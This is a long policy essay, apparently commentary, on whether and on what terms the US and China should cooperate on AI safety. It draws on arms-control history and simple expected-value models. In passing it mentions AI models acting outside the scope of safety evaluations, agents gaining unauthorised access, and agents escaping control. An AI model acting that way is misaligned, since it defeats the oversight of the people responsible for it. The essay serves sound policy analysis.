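A commentary in War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons. If a government believes winning the AI race would give it a lasting monopoly, it has less reason to accept a tie. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it expects *G* to be very large, so an agreement would need extremely thorough monitoring of the laboratories each side most wants to protect.

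### What a refusal to be inspected means

A government that turns inspectors away does not necessarily have something to hide. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials assumed that Iraq was hiding something because it had turned inspectors away. They had some grounds, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. But Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

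Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors because he feared for his life. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Almost all the obstruction took place at his palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office, which guarded him. In recordings captured after the invasion, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

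The choice of sites did not show at the time whether Iraq was hiding weapons or only feared a coup, because the same office was also responsible for hiding weapons programmes. Iraq would have kept inspectors out of that office's buildings in either case.

A better test is to offer a check that reveals less. Suppose that an official thinks it equally likely that a rival is cheating or honest, and that a cheat would refuse an intrusive inspection 95 per cent of the time and an honest government 80 per cent. A refusal should raise the official's estimate that the rival is cheating only from 50 to 54 per cent. The official then proposes a narrower check that would still detect a breach, which a cheat would refuse 90 per cent of the time and an honest government only 20 per cent. If the rival refuses again, the estimate rises to 84 per cent. If it accepts, the estimate falls to 13 per cent. (All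 the inputs are illustrative.)

Both governments would probably fail the intrusive version of this test in AI. China would not want American inspectors near computers that might also serve its armed forces, and American companies would not want Chinese inspectors near their model weights. Before drawing conclusions from the other's refusal, each government should ask whether it would admit the same inspectors to its own laboratories, as the Americans eventually did with their missile factories. Neutral inspectors might make both more willing, but after Iraq they would want to know who the inspectors really worked for.

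If a government refuses every check that could detect a breach, its promise is unverified, even if its reason for refusing is honest. A rival that relies on the promise takes the same risk either way.

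## Whether to cooperate, and on what terms

American politicians disagree about whether safety talks with China are worth the risk, and their views do not strictly follow party lines. Semafor collected the views of three senators after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and thought talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted to see the details.

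### The case for refusing

Opponents of talks argue that the rival gains more from them, that nobody can know whether it is sincere, and that nobody can punish it for cheating, so talks are a net loss. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argue much of this in *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024).

Their main evidence that China gains more is the case of the AP1000, a nuclear reactor made by the American company Westinghouse. In 2006, China agreed to build its nuclear-energy programme around the reactor. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole Westinghouse's technical and design data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They expect Beijing to trade apparent cooperation on AI safety for looser technology restrictions, break its promises, and then demand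 more concessions to keep them in future. American hawks also worry about delay, according to Kimmel.

But Westinghouse was supplying a reactor, so its Chinese partners had to learn a good deal about how it worked, whereas a government can warn of an AI accident without explaining how the model works. What a rival gains depends on what it is given, so the Westinghouse case is a good argument against joint development but gives little reason to reject a hotline. A government can also gain less than its rival and still be better off than without talks, unless the difference is large enough to decide the competition.

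A government can decide whether to cooperate without being certain of its rival's sincerity, which nobody can be. It needs only a rough estimate and an idea of how much harm a mistake would do. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has spent seven years in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security. He says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue takes place in a context of "mutual interest", not mutual trust. If both governments want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, each can believe the other about that even if it believes very little else the other says.

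The claim that nobody can punish cheating is better supported. De la Bruyère and Picarsic point out that China has long insisted that it follows United Nations sanctions on North Korea, some of which it voted for. In 2022, the G7, the European Union and three other countries unsuccessfully asked it to stop helping sanctioned petroleum products reach North Korea. This is a serious objection to any agreement that gives a party a strong reason to cheat. It matters less for exchanges that either side can stop. If one government gives no warnings of accidents, the other can stop giving them too, just as the American and Soviet navies could have gone back to harassing each other.

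Even if all these claims were true, talks might not be a net loss, because staying away also has consequences. Senator Blumenthal worries about theft, for example, but Chinese companies already copy American models without relying on talks, so theft counts against talks only to the extent that talks increase it. De la Bruyère and Picarsic want cooperation to be "earned, not assumed", which is milder than refusing it. If there are no talks, China can't earn cooperation through them, so Washington would have to say which actions inside China would count.

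A Chinese official could make the same case against the United States. Both countries joined the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and President Trump unilaterally withdrew the United States from it in 2018. A former American export-control official has said publicly that talks help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities. The Chinese official might conclude that the United States uses talks to collect information, keeps its export controls in place and reverses its commitments when a new president takes office.

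### The case for talking

Supporters of talks usually start by arguing that some AI dangers threaten both countries. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes that people can misuse a model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two scholars who say that a cyberattack that stopped much of China's manufacturing would have worldwide effects like those of the COVID-19 pandemic. The accidents of 2026 also involved a Chinese model. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations.

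However, countries that share a danger may still not work together to reduce it. Suppose a precaution takes 6 points from the country that adopts it and gives each of two countries 4 points in added safety. If both adopt it, each gains 8 − 6 = 2. If only one does, it loses 2 while the other gains 4. Each is better off leaving the work to the other, even though both would prefer joint action to none. De la Bruyère and Picarsic think China has behaved this way on climate change, by making pledges while starting to build record numbers of coal plants. Their argument is weaker for precautions that a country would want to take for its own sake, such as stopping its own AI agents from escaping.

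Supporters also have to show that the two governments need each other's help. Much safety work needs no foreign partner, since each country can test its own models and repair its own software. But MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. An American law can't change how a Chinese company trains its models. The Americans could publish their test results without any negotiation and leave Beijing to act on them. That works for a general warning, but it is a bad way to share the exact questions that got a model to help with a pathogen, because criminals could use them too.

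Rivals have cooperated without trust before. During the Cold War, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of data about missiles. American contacts with China have been more fragile. Besides the suspensions over Taiwan, Kimmel mentions major pullbacks after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet. A channel that closes in a crisis is worth much less, because that is when the two governments would need it most.

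The arguments for and against talks conflict less than they seem to, because the objections are strongest against large bargains, such as chips for safety promises, while the best case for talking is for narrow exchanges about accidents and terrorists. Chris McGuire wants stricter export controls and does not expect Beijing to negotiate in good faith, but MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that these controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

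### How likely does sincerity have to be?

Let *B* be the benefit of cooperating with a serious rival and *L* the loss from cooperating with a feigning one, both compared with staying away. If *p* is the probability that the rival is serious, cooperation is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

With *B* = 10 and *L* = 5, the threshold is 5/15, or 33 per cent. If better terms cut *L* to 1, the threshold falls to 1/11, or 9 per cent. An official who sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival is serious should therefore refuse the original terms and accept the better ones.

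The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*, so a precaution that halves both doesn't change it. Anything that makes cooperation less useful without lowering *L* raises the threshold. For example, if there is an even chance that a quarrel will close a channel before anyone needs it, the channel's expected benefit falls from 10 to 5, and the threshold rises from 33 to 50 per cent.

Much of the disagreement over talks is about *L* and *B* rather than whether China or America is sincere. Someone who thinks that the first country to build a far superior AI will dominate the world may set *L*, the loss from an exploited pause, at 990, and would then need to be 99 per cent sure that the rival was serious. Someone who thinks that the same pause might prevent a catastrophe could set *B* at 990 and agree to it even if the rival was very unlikely to be serious. The two could agree on all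 the evidence about the rival's intentions and still reach opposite conclusions. The rule is therefore most useful for modest measures, where neither number is so extreme.

The rule also treats the rival as either serious or feigning. A government could be serious about terrorists but feign seriousness about limits on its best models, so the rule would need a separate estimate for each subject.

### Dismissing a serious rival

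A government that refuses to cooperate avoids an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L* but gives up an expected benefit of *pB*. With *p* = 20 per cent, *B* = 10 and *L* = 1, it avoids a loss of 0.8 and gives up a benefit of 2. A mistaken refusal is hard to notice afterwards. If a rival deceives a negotiator, journalists and legislators can point to the broken promise, but nobody can point to an accident that an unsigned agreement would have prevented. Officials who worry about their reputations will therefore tend to refuse too often.

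The 2024 talks in Geneva may have led some Americans into this mistake. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He thinks the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda because nobody had done the groundwork. Hass does not claim to have been there, but if he is right, anyone who concluded from Geneva that Beijing was not serious was partly reacting to poor preparation, for which Washington shared responsibility.

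Mutual suspicion can also prevent cooperation between two governments that both want it. Suppose each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other is serious, and will come forward only if it sees at least a 33 per cent chance of real cooperation. Both would come forward if they expected every serious government to do so. But if each suspects that only half of serious governments would, it sees just a 30 per cent chance of cooperation and waits.

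Each government then sees that the other has waited. A feigning government always waits and a serious one waits half the time, so each lowers its estimate that the other is serious from 60 to 43 per cent. A second round of waiting lowers it to 27 per cent. By then neither would come forward even if it expected every serious government to do so. This can happen when both governments are serious and neither has done anything hostile.

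Cutting *L* to 1 largely removes the problem, because each government then needs only a 9 per cent chance of real cooperation. It will come forward unless it expects fewer than about 15 per cent of serious governments to do the same. So a government that makes talks safer for its rival also makes a serious rival more likely to come forward.

### A poll of people who have tried

Jay Kimmel asked two groups which subjects an official dialogue should cover: experts who had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that governments could make real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

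Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former participants in official talks thought only two topics had a better than even chance of productive discussion: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked near the top: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons threats that AI might enable; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors such as terrorists; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. Only the last was also among the two topics that the official group rated above 50 per cent. The other three ranked high because of their value or because the unofficial group was optimistic about them, so someone who trusts the former negotiators more would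 choose a different agenda.

Both groups' answers may be unreliable. Official talks with China have often failed, and people who took part in them may underrate a subject that worries Beijing more than it used to. People in unofficial dialogues chose to take part and mostly meet Chinese experts who are willing to talk, so they may be too optimistic. Few people have done either kind of work, so a few answers could move a topic past the 50 per cent line.

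The poll also didn't measure what a feigning partner could gain from each topic. Repairing open-source software scores well for feasibility, but a partner could use a list of unrepaired flaws to break into computers. Kimmel notes that this topic would require close cooperation. His respondents estimated the threshold's *B* and the chance of getting it, but not its *L*.

### Terms that limit the loss

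Seth Center told WVIA that American negotiators should verify any agreement and keep the American lead in AI. He also advised them to keep their expectations low, because China is unlikely to put AI risks above its geopolitical ambitions.

The advice about leading is the hardest to apply. It rules out trading chips for promises, but Center does not say whether the United States should accept an agreement that made both countries safer but slightly narrowed its lead. According to Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries should show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership, but his remark leaves the same question open.

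Several terms can reduce what a government loses if its counterpart is only feigning seriousness. The most important may be not to promise restraint in exchange for talks alone. If neither side delays a training run or a trade measure for an upcoming meeting, neither can gain by dragging out the talks. However, each side's other policies will continue to offend the other, as the chip rule did in November 2026, and a serious counterpart may walk out. Risky work also continues during the talks, which is a problem if the danger is urgent.

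One side can limit its loss by cooperating in small reciprocal steps, as the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed during the Cold War. It makes a small concession, invites a response, and goes further only if it gets one. If a concession that risks 5 points can be cut into ten equal parts, and a feigning rival reveals itself by ignoring the first, the loss is only 0.5 and the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. A patient rival might answer nine small steps in order to exploit a large tenth one, so the later steps have to stay small too. Some concessions, such as handing over a model's weights, can't be divided. The method is also slow. Ten steps at one every three months would take two and a half years, during which companies would release many new models.

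MacCarthy and Schonander prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. Each government would explain which tests and safeguards it uses and adopt whatever it finds sensible, without making its conduct depend on the other's. Like the 2024 nuclear statement, parallel action carries very little risk of exploitation but can't get either side to accept a limit it would not have chosen alone.

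Deadlines protect against talks that go on for years without a result. Hass warns, however, that progress in the Brookings dialogue has been "very jagged", with several unproductive meetings followed by a sudden advance. A strict deadline might have ended the dialogue just before one of these advances. It can also push the side that wants an agreement more to accept bad terms. Negotiators could instead set dates for particular pieces of work, such as a draft definition of an AI incident, and withdraw a concession if a date is missed, without ending the whole dialogue.

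The US and China need to define which incidents their planned AI incident channel will cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Only Triolo's trigger would require the US to call Beijing if an American agent got into a Chinese health database without damaging anything. Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents.

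Agreeing on words can take a long time, and a rival can learn from a precise definition what it can do without triggering a warning. The US and Chinese governments haven't even agreed on what to call the subject. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry replied that it respected the American wording, but did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

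Technical experts make it harder for a delegation to fill the time with general statements. But Asia Society points out that both governments lack the institutions to supply such experts. Experts also know more secrets than diplomats do, so bringing them increases the risk of leaks. Kimmel suggests that governments could get some of this expertise by asking companies and scientists for written comments before the talks, as Washington did before setting up the Board of Trade with China.

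Keeping safety separate from trade stops either government from demanding concessions in return for its cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave three subjects out of the talks: American export controls, Chinese access to the most advanced American models, and China's practice of publishing its models for anyone to download. They think Beijing would see pressure over published models as an indirect attempt to restrain its industry.

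This separation would be hard to achieve. The September summit that set up the AI dialogue also produced a $30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts, and the same senior officials handle both subjects. China may also have less reason to attend if it can't raise the restrictions it cares about most. MacCarthy and Schonander also acknowledge that published models are a safety problem, since users can remove their safeguards. They would let the two sides discuss how to make such models safer but not whether China should publish them.

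Finally, the parties can limit what they share. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American research institute IAPS, suggests subjects that should add little to a model's abilities, such as detecting when a system behaves hazardously or keeping systems safe when they interact.

Such limits also make the talks less useful. The table compares an open exchange with a limited one that reduces the loss (*L*) from 5 to 1 and the benefit (*B*) from 10 to 4. Each entry is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, calculated with invented values.

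| Chance that the rival is serious | Open exchange | Limited exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 30% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 |

A government should stay away if it puts the chance that the rival is serious below 20 per cent, choose the limited exchange between 20 and 40 per cent, and choose the open one above that. It should loosen the limits as the evidence improves, because so much caution is wasteful with a partner that has proved itself.

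### After a breach

All of these terms limit the damage from a feigning partner, but an agreement that restricts AI development would also need a way to respond to cheating. Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts re-examined in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001).

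Iklé distinguished between restoring the military situation that existed before the agreement and punishing the violator. Restoration is a weak deterrent, because a violator caught cheating ends up no worse off than if it had never cheated. Iklé summed up the violator's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If *q* is the chance of detection and *g* the gain from undetected cheating, then with restoration alone the violator can expect to gain (1 − *q*)*g*, which is positive unless detection is certain. An additional penalty *P* deters it only if *qP* > (1 − *q*)*g*. When the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. When it is 88 per cent, as in the earlier example of six independent checks, a penalty of about 14 per cent of the gain is enough.

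In AI, restoration might not leave the two sides level. If one country secretly trained models for six months while the other paused, the honest country could resume training the day it found out, but it would still have lost the six months.

Punishing a breach is also difficult. Iklé expected world opinion to have little effect because people forget quickly, and he thought an injured country might hesitate to endanger policies that seemed more important than a breach it could no longer prevent. He wrote that to deter cheating, governments had to show they would make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a more intense arms race. The equivalent in AI would be to answer a broken pause by developing models faster than before. That would increase the danger the pause was meant to reduce, so a rival might not believe the threat.

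Trade penalties would not have this drawback. But a government that has kept trade out of the safety talks would have to bring it in after a breach, so it should decide beforehand whether it is willing to.

Roberts is less pessimistic than Iklé about sanctions. He cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who said they helped bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon five years after Roberts wrote, so any effect the sanctions had did not last.

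Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions, but the resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran kept Iran's friends from using a veto to block the return of old sanctions. If a party complained of a serious violation, those sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, a mechanism known as "snapback" (UN News, 2025).

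France, Germany and Britain complained about Iran in August 2025. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to continue Iran's sanctions relief, and that the sanctions returned on 28 September. The three European governments said Iran had not seriously engaged with their offer of an extension. Iran's foreign minister said he had made workable proposals and France could not get American approval for them.

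Enforcement did not resume automatically when the sanctions did. China and Russia argue that the Europeans had no right to use the mechanism and that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the committee that oversees the sanctions had neither a chair nor a panel of experts that month, and China and Russia had rejected the proposed candidates for the panel. Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported that the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate in September, although eleven members voted for it. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every country, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*. Iran was still denying this in a letter of 2 December 2026, according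 to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

It is hard to tell how the sanctions affected Iran's behaviour. Iran responded by saying it would suspend a new inspection arrangement, but it had already stopped cooperating with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A wider war followed in February 2026. By July, the International Atomic Energy Agency said it could no longer fully monitor the nuclear programme, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

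Snapback was also one-sided, because it could restore sanctions on Iran but could not penalise the United States for leaving the agreement in 2018. Iran's main way to retaliate was to resume the activities it had given up, which then became the grounds for penalising it. Any Chinese official who studied the case would want an AI agreement to treat withdrawal by either side the same way.

The United States and China can each veto Security Council action against them, so an AI agreement between them would have to rely on penalties that each can apply without a vote. They might agree, for example, that a government that conceals a serious incident loses access to the other's testing methods for six months, while the emergency line stays open. They would still have to agree that a breach had happened. Iklé thought the evidence had to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial", and Roberts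 writes that American claims about Soviet chemical and biological weapons in the 1980s failed to convince many allies. He adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

A six-month suspension might be enough to deter cheating on an agreement on incident warnings, where there is little to gain by cheating, but it would do little to deter a country from secretly training a model that put it far ahead.
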